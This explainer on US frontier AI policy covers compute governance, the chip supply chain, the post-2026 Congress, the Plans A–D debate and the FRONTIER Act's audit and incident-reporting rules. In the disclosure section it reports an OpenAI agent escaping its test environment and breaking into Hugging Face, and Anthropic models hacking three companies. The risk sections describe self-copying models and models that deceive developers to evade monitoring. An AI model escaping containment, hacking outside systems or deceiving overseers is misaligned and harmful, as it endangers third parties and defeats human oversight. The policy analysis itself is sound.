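# US policy on frontier AI development and the role of other countries

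## Frontier AI development and the governments that can affect it

US policy on frontier AI covers what the federal government does, or could do, about the risks of building the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. US bills usually define frontier models by the computing power used in training, by cost or by capability, and they often add a threshold for the developer's revenue or spending. The policy measures available to governments range from audit requirements for developers to export licences for chips. Other countries matter because American developers depend on foreign machines and factories, and because US law mostly does not reach developers outside the United States.

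### What training takes, and who does it

A developer trains a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit a very large body of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. All three inputs require skilled staff, who are scarce.

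Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a roughly 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Developers keep buying them because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's basic performance improves fairly smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Particular skills are harder to predict from these laws and can appear suddenly. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a bigger training run will produce a better model without knowing what the model will be able to do.

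Frontier AI development requires computing on an industrial scale. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that has become the standard unit of comparison, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growing 3.3 times a year since 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026, when the total was about 15 million, the chips needed over 10 gigawatts, or about twice the consumption of New York City. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

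Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google, which designs many of its own chips, held the most. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts. A government that wants to know who is training which models can therefore ask a handful of cloud companies as well as the developers.

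The American companies that Congress worries about most are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models. China also has frontier developers, including Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the two countries far ahead of all others. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Those figures are a year and a half old, but Germany, Japan and France were so far behind that the ranking has probably not changed.

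### The risks

Misuse is the simplest danger to describe, in which someone asks a model to help design a pathogen or write a computer virus, and it does. Sastry and colleagues point out that the harm need not be proportional to how widely people use the model, since one user can pass a design on to thousands. Many US bills use the term "catastrophic risk" here, which they typically define as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes.

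Loss of control means that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it in time. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues treated this as a possibility for future models, which might copy themselves across networks like a computer worm. They thought the danger could be greater inside the company before release, because a model there may have access to private code and its own weights. House Democratic committee leaders now treat the risk as more than hypothetical and have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment incidents (cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions) within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

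Competition makes both dangers worse by shortening safety work. A developer that delays a model for three months of testing bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public and a less careful rival may take its customers. Governments are similarly tempted to cut safety work short when they fear that another country will get ahead. Investors also value speed. According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, partly from concern that a new Congress would slow AI development. Doubts about the return on AI spending also drove the fall, so it is only weak evidence of how strong the pressure on developers is.

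In most industries, the law concentrates on how people sell and use a product. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but argue that they would be inadequate against the most severe risks. Running a copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Thieves can steal a model's weights, and some developers publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires tens of thousands of chips in a small number of places. Governments therefore have to act during development if they want to deal with only a small number of people.

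### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Algorithms and data are information, so once someone publishes them, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can take them back. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip is a physical object that can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, cooling equipment and power supply. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs as follows, with talent as a secondary input. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements.

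| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Ease of excluding users | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Regulating AI development through compute has limits. A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or serving web pages. Finding out requires reports from the operator, which somewhat reduce customers' privacy. Users can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely. Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks. This is limited evidence,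 since parameter count does not measure training compute and the models may differ on other tasks. Still, a legal threshold that Congress sets at a fixed number of operations will catch fewer dangerous models over time unless someone updates it.

### The chip supply chain

The AI chip supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply much of the equipment that coats, etches and cleans the silicon wafers, and American firms make other essential machines.

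Those machines go to factories, mostly in East Asia. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Samsung, in South Korea, is a distant second in making advanced chips for outside customers. Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

The factories make chips designed mainly in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own designs. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share above 90%, but that older figure covers only graphics processors for data centres and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has a small and growing share. The finished chips go into data centres around the world, with the largest concentration in the United States.

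No government controls the whole AI chip supply chain, but several could interrupt it. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or some legal means of pressure, to control what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. Because new suppliers would take years to appear, control over any one link is valuable, and countries subject to such controls have a reason to develop their own suppliers.

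### Who can act in Washington

A new legal duty on frontier developers, such as submitting to audits, normally requires an act of Congress. A member introduces a bill, committees revise it, the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past the filibuster, a delaying tactic. Few bills on a contested subject pass on their own, so members try to attach their proposals to legislation that Congress passes every year, especially government funding bills and the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress can also investigate without passing a law, and its committees can compel witnesses to testify.

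An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote and can take effect at once, but the president can use only the powers that the Constitution or an existing statute provides, and a successor can revoke it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require companies to report large computing clusters to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

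An agency rule is more durable than an order and narrower than a statute. Congress gives an agency a task by law, and the agency writes the binding details, in most fields after publishing a draft and taking comments. For frontier AI, the most important agency is the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. These rules ban the sale of certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Congress has exempted them from most of the usual procedure, so Commerce can move quickly. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).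 Neither step needed a vote in Congress. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

Federal courts decide whether a president or an agency has gone beyond the law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover frontier models is more likely to lose in court. Courts also hear claims for damages against developers. State legislatures have passed AI laws too, and the National Law Review expects the laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the baseline for companies.

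### The November 2026 election

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress from Trump's Republicans. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 4 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favored in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democrats also gained nine Senate seats and will hold a 56–44 majority there, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

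When the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, Democrats will choose committee chairs, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker of the House, and Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, is set to become majority leader. Hearings on AI safety incidents will probably come before any legislation. Lawmakers and their staff told Reuters they also plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on developers' liability for harm. It is less clear who will lead this work. Jeffries had not ruled out a special House committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, as Lau and colleagues note.

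Trump remains president until January 2029, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since suggested that he might cooperate on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, they need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. The administration keeps control of export licences and model testing at CAISI in any case.

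Observers disagree about how likely AI legislation is, though they agree that a serious incident could play a large part in its passage. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. According to the National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach without a major AI incident, since Democrats are divided among themselves over licensing, liability and taxation, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential race. Chip controls may pass without such an incident. The outgoing Congress is still working on the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, and both Jeffries and the current Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, support adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

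## How to judge whether a policy measure is promising

The new Congress will have more AI proposals than it can pass, and supporters will call most of them promising. They may mean that a measure would greatly reduce the risk, that it could pass, or that it would do little harm if it turned out to be a mistake. A measure can have one of these qualities without the others, so it helps to assess each one separately.

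### Sorting measures by harm, design and actor

Two measures are hard to compare if they address different problems. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI legislation by the harm it addresses, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets. The six kinds of harm are misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. The media describe both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but the first is about biased decisions and the second is about catastrophic risk. Most frontier AI policy belongs under security threats, though the fit is imperfect because the paper discusses that category mainly in terms of attackers and weapons, and has no category for loss of control.

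A policy measure can target any part of the AI supply chain, from chip companies and cloud providers, through data suppliers and model developers, to the businesses that deploy AI, the platforms that support them and the end users. Measures aimed at the start of this chain affect harmful and beneficial uses alike, so a limit on chip sales constrains medical research as much as weapons work. Measures aimed at users can single out a harmful use, but they rarely reach a foreign government or an anonymous criminal. One advantage of targeting cloud providers is that they already meter each customer's use and can cut off access at once.

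Policymakers designing a measure must choose between preventing harm and responding to it. Prevention makes most sense when harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they may restrict too much. Policymakers must also choose between weakening attackers and strengthening defences. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, because restrictions on dangerous capabilities encourage workarounds and often need a powerful central enforcer.

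| Measure | Actor it targets | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chip designers and manufacturers | Keep computing power from adversaries |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud providers | Stop foreign developers from renting chips anonymously |
| Outside audits | Frontier developers | Find unsafe practices before they cause harm |
| Incident reports | Frontier developers | Help officials and other companies respond sooner |
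| Liability for damage | Developers or deployers | Compensate victims and deter carelessness |

### Seven tests

The size of a measure's effect is the amount of risk it would remove if it worked as intended. The effect depends heavily on enforcement. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether officials can observe compliance, which agency would enforce the duty, and whether the penalties would deter anyone. They cite crime research that found the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so paying for inspectors may achieve more than raising a fine.

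A measure's chance of adoption is separate from how effective it would be, and more effective measures are often less likely to be adopted. For example, a rule that would seriously slow frontier developers gives them a strong reason to lobby against it.

A robust measure helps in most plausible futures and does serious harm in few or none. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes checking this by writing down a plausible course of events in which the measure makes the world better. The group, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, thinks many proposals fail this test. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, uses a related method. It combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures and deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each future and consider what would change.

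The time a measure needs to take effect matters because AI capabilities change quickly. A new inspection agency, for example, may need years to hire and train its staff. Durability, the chance that a measure survives a change of administration, is usually lowest for an executive order.

A policy measure's side effects can include cost and lost privacy, but for frontier AI the most serious may be concentrated power. Officials who can cut off a company's access to computing power could use that authority against companies the governing party dislikes. Some measures also depend on other countries. The US government can require American developers to accept audits without foreign help, but it needs China's cooperation to verify a treaty with China.

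The requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order to report large computing clusters passed some of these tests and failed others. The president could adopt it quickly, without a vote in Congress or help from abroad. The information would have been useful whether AI progress turned out to be fast or slow. But the direct effect was small, because a list of clusters does not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. The requirement was also easy to reverse, and Trump revoked the order within 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring reports on frontier development, including security practices and safety test results, but Curl and Rozenshtein still listed it as a proposal in March 2026.

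### Plans A to D

Whether a measure is robust depends on which futures seem plausible. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, sorts these futures into four plans. Marsh gives his own views, though he says most of the group's staff tentatively agree. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that would far exceed them. Alignment is the work of making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

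- Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow the development of superintelligence. Each side needs a way to check that the other is not training forbidden models.
- In Plan B the US government takes charge without a strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, then spends that lead on alignment research carried out largely by AI. It works with willing developers and sabotages others, including Chinese projects.
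- Under Plan C the government does little and a fairly cautious company leads. The company gathers as much compute as it can, hoping to buy time for alignment work later.
- Plan D is a race between companies in which the leader is not concerned about alignment, although a handful of its employees work on it.

Marsh ranks the plans in that order. He thinks Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover, by AI or by a small group of people, compared with Plan B. His main objection to Plan B is that the race has no safe end. The United States could try to gain enough power to impose its will on China, or hand control early to AI systems that may be misaligned. China could see either move coming and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries could still make a deal later, but it would be harder to verify after years of secret chip production. Plan B also lets leaders claim that national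 security requires secrecy and exclusive access to the best models.

Marsh considers Plans C and D worse because, without government oversight, at least one company would very probably rush to build a misaligned superintelligence, and the risk of war with China would not be much lower. He still thinks Plan C or D is the most likely outcome and Plan A the least likely, so he looks for measures that make Plans A and B more likely or improve the result under any plan.

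Marsh is confident of two measures. One is to make the government more aware of where AI development is heading. He proposes a joint committee of both chambers, perhaps limited to two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena developers. The special House committee that Jeffries had not ruled out in October would be a smaller version. Marsh also wants agencies to hire more technical experts. He concedes that more expertise could help an administration pass bad rules or take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback.

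The other priority is to prepare for a deal with China, whether or not anyone signs one soon. This includes diplomatic contact, a registry of AI chips, and a way to limit data centres to running approved models. Waiting makes verification harder, because China is building its own chip supply chain and there are more chips to find each year. Marsh suggests a first deal in which each country opens its large data centres to checks and shares information on its AI progress, without limiting what either can build. The case for both priorities is that they cost little and keep options open. That seems right for awareness even if AGI is far away, since a competent committee could find that out. Some of the money spent preparing for a deal would then be wasted, though that would probably not be a disaster.

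Marsh does not know whether chip export controls do more good than harm. They would help under Plan B if AGI came soon, because China would have less compute. But they also encourage smuggling, which hides chips that a Plan A agreement would need to count, and they give China a reason to make its own chips.

### The bargaining argument

Marsh's doubt about export controls comes partly from negotiation theory. A government should sign a deal only if it is better than the government's fallback, known as the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). For the United States, the fallback is to keep racing. Export controls improve that fallback, as would a law allowing the government to pool the country's compute. If the race is zero-sum, whatever improves the American fallback worsens China's, which gives China more reason to sign but the United States less.

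The same step can first help and then hurt. Suppose a deal on fixed terms is worth 60 points to each country.

| Situation | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 65 | China refuses |
| The US gains 8 points at China's expense | 58 | 57 | Both sign |
| The US gains another 8 points | 66 | 49 | The US refuses |

Racing is worth a combined 115 points to the two countries in every row and the deal is worth 120, so some split of the 120 would always satisfy both. In the last row, China could offer better terms, such as 68 points for the United States and 52 for itself. The terms of a real deal may be less flexible. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a critic, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that enshrines American superiority.

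The race may also not be zero-sum. If the United States found a way to race more safely, its fallback might rise by 10 points while China's stayed the same. The fallbacks would then total 125, and no split of a deal worth 120 could satisfy both. Marsh warns that this can happen when both governments are already close to wanting a deal. A stronger US position is more useful when Washington wants an agreement and Beijing is stalling. Officials cannot tell whether strengthening the US position makes a deal more or less likely unless they know which government is more reluctant.

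### Objections to the ranking

The ranking drew much wider criticism in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which Plan A succeeds. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe. *AI 2040* also describes the plans a little differently, and uses "burn the lead", Marsh's other name for Plan B, for Plan C.

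Many critics do not expect superintelligence soon. If they are right, Plan A imposes large burdens to prevent a development that was not imminent. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, agrees that anyone who doubts it should oppose the plan. The main disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming soon, because the answer determines which futures count as plausible.

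Others accept the danger but doubt that either government would agree to Plan A. Mowshowitz reports that even Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who supports the plan, thinks it is unlikely to happen. A low chance of adoption is a reason to favour measures that would also help if the plan failed, though it does not show that Plan A is worse than the alternatives. Mowshowitz replies that governments sometimes accept ideas that looked impossible months earlier, as they did with lockdowns and cash payments during Covid. Those examples show that opinion can change quickly in a crisis, but it might not move towards this deal.

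The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the plan's controls on computing would lead to authoritarian government and violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. He favours outside audits and a society in which power stays divided. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that letting a few countries trigger a worldwide loss of compute concentrates less power than letting them disable only their rivals' compute. Naam's objection is strongest if the threat is remote, because an uncontrolled race could also concentrate power if superintelligence is close.

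Some critics want a stricter plan. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that people who use AI to solve alignment will settle on wrong answers, and he prefers a complete halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It concedes that the treaty would give up the US lead, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

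Buterin is unsure how fast AI will progress. He favours measures that are worth taking whether progress is fast or slow, such as more secure hardware and better protection against pandemics. He also suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

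### Putting numbers on a measure

Expected value is one way to weigh a measure that helps in some futures and harms in others. Multiply the value in each future by that future's probability, then add the results. In this invented example, a risky measure is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 6 − 3.2 = 2.8

A modest measure worth +3 in every future has an expected value of 3, slightly higher than that of the risky measure, even though the risky measure is much better in the more likely future.

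The same numbers show why Marsh puts awareness first. If officials could learn which future they were in before choosing between the two measures, they would take the risky one when it was worth +10 and the modest one otherwise. The expected value would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. The knowledge would add 4.2 points, more than either measure is worth alone. Real officials would learn less than this and might learn it too late.

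The chance of adoption can reverse the ranking. If a campaign would give the risky measure a 50% chance of passing and the modest one a 20% chance, and neither would pass without a campaign, then campaigning for the risky measure has an expected value of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the modest one.

Such numbers help show what a ranking depends on, but they are too rough to separate measures with similar scores. No one has measured the effect of a treaty or a stop power on catastrophic risk, so the scores are guesses. The probabilities are not much better. When the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a workshop on AI policy, an average of only five or six people answered each question. The organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or different forecasters could easily change them. In the example,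 the risky measure overtakes the modest one once the probability of the good future passes 0.61. If we know only that this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the risky measure is worth anything from 1 to 4.6, and the calculation cannot show which measure is better.

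## Disclosure, outside audits and the federal agency behind them

Disclosure and outside audits are among the least contested proposals for frontier AI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates both support them already, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The argument for them has four premises:

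1. Developers know more about their models than officials or the public do.
2. Some serious risks stay hidden because of that gap.
3. Disclosure and audits would close most of the gap.
4. Officials who know more will act better.

There is good evidence that the gap exists and hides risks. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI announced it was responsible five days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In both cases the public learned which developer was responsible because the developer announced it. The public cannot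 tell from voluntary announcements how many other incidents developers have kept quiet.

Disclosure and audits might not close the gap. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. An auditor might find what the developer missed, but outside testing has risks too. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, which allowed Anthropic's models to reach the three companies. How much an audit law would reveal depends on its details. The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act.

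### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress takes office on 3 January, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

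The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers. The totals for revenue and AI spending cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

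| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

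OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX probably all belong in the top tier. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that sells nothing stays in the bottom tier however much it spends.

An official at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That is sensible if training becomes cheap enough for harmless models to pass 10²⁶ operations. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, the thresholds would need to be lower, and Congress would have to pass another law to change them.

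### Safety frameworks and model reports

A large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects the model's weights from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover the decision to use a model inside the company, which matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The company must follow its framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

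Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks encourages them to write vague ones. To counter this, the bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Much of the framework duty's effect therefore depends on regulations not yet written, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes them.

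Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would also have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the results of risk assessments and outsiders' role in those assessments. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details, but they would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. Knowingly false statements would be illegal, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

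### Incident reports

Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
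- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. It did not cause the deaths or the $1 billion in damage that the definition of catastrophic risk requires. It looks like a loss of control, but the bill does not define that term, so a company's lawyers could dispute whether it was one. The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one.

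Another duty for large developers would partly make up for this. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That would give officials some information about models the public has never seen, even in a quarter without incidents.

Other members of Congress have proposed different reporting rules. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to report events and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up the development of stronger models on its own. Supporters quoted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* want the government to learn of such capabilities before anyone uses them. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would also cover failures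 of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make incident reporting voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide probably wouldn't report.

### Two kinds of audit

The bill's simpler audit checks whether a company kept the commitments in its framework. Every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to do this once a year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor needs relevant expertise but not a government licence.

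Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a government licence, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The auditor can demand unredacted records and interview staff. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.

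The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when a developer must take corrective action, and does not itself require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order restricting the model.

The standard the auditor applies is also looser than it sounds. Safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The measures pass as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 4%:

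$40 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.04

So a 3% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be acceptable. These numbers are invented, but nobody can measure the real probabilities to within a few percentage points. One competent auditor might estimate 2% and another 6%, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The definition also counts all benefits together, although the people who profit from a model may not be those it endangers. Regulations could set more concrete tests, and would need to for different auditors to reach similar results.

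### What a violation would cost

Breaking the disclosure or audit rules would cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that broke three rules for 30 days could owe:

3 violations × 30 days × $1 million = $90 million

How much this hurts depends on the company's revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). That makes $90 million less than half a percent of a year's revenue, or about 40 hours of sales. The share is probably smaller now, since Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure more than three times as high. But $90 million is more than three years' revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

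A company could therefore profit from breaking the rules. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $1.7 billion a month. If skipping a safety step let it release a model early and raised that month's revenue by 6%, it would gain about $100 million, slightly more than the maximum fine, before counting the cost of serving the extra customers. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order compliance. That threat is probably more serious than the fine for the richest developers, since they cannot pay to ignore a court order.

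### How the bill has changed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions. The main differences between the June draft and the July bill appear in the *Section-by-Section Summary* that the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan published for each.

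| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers that need a licensed auditor | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Official or office that licenses auditors | CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Funding for the agency | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | None listed |
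| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None listed |

The July bill also adds a public register of large developers and emergency powers for the Secretary of Commerce. It requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on whether private AI auditors are independent. Safety groups mostly welcomed the changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he saw flaws and thought it would be hard to pass. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions compiled by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, which is not a fair sample of opinion. Even in that collection, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked for clearer auditing provisions.

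Removing the whistleblower section weakens the audits, because an auditor can ask for any record but has to know that it exists. Employees often know, and the June draft would have given them some protection against being fired for reporting violations of federal AI law.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of another revision. It extends incident reporting to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This would probably settle whether a case like Hugging Face counts. The outline also covers models that deceive their developers, which the July bill already covers in serious cases. The government would assign evaluators to developers, and a new Office of AI Security would oversee the system. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors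 largely without people.

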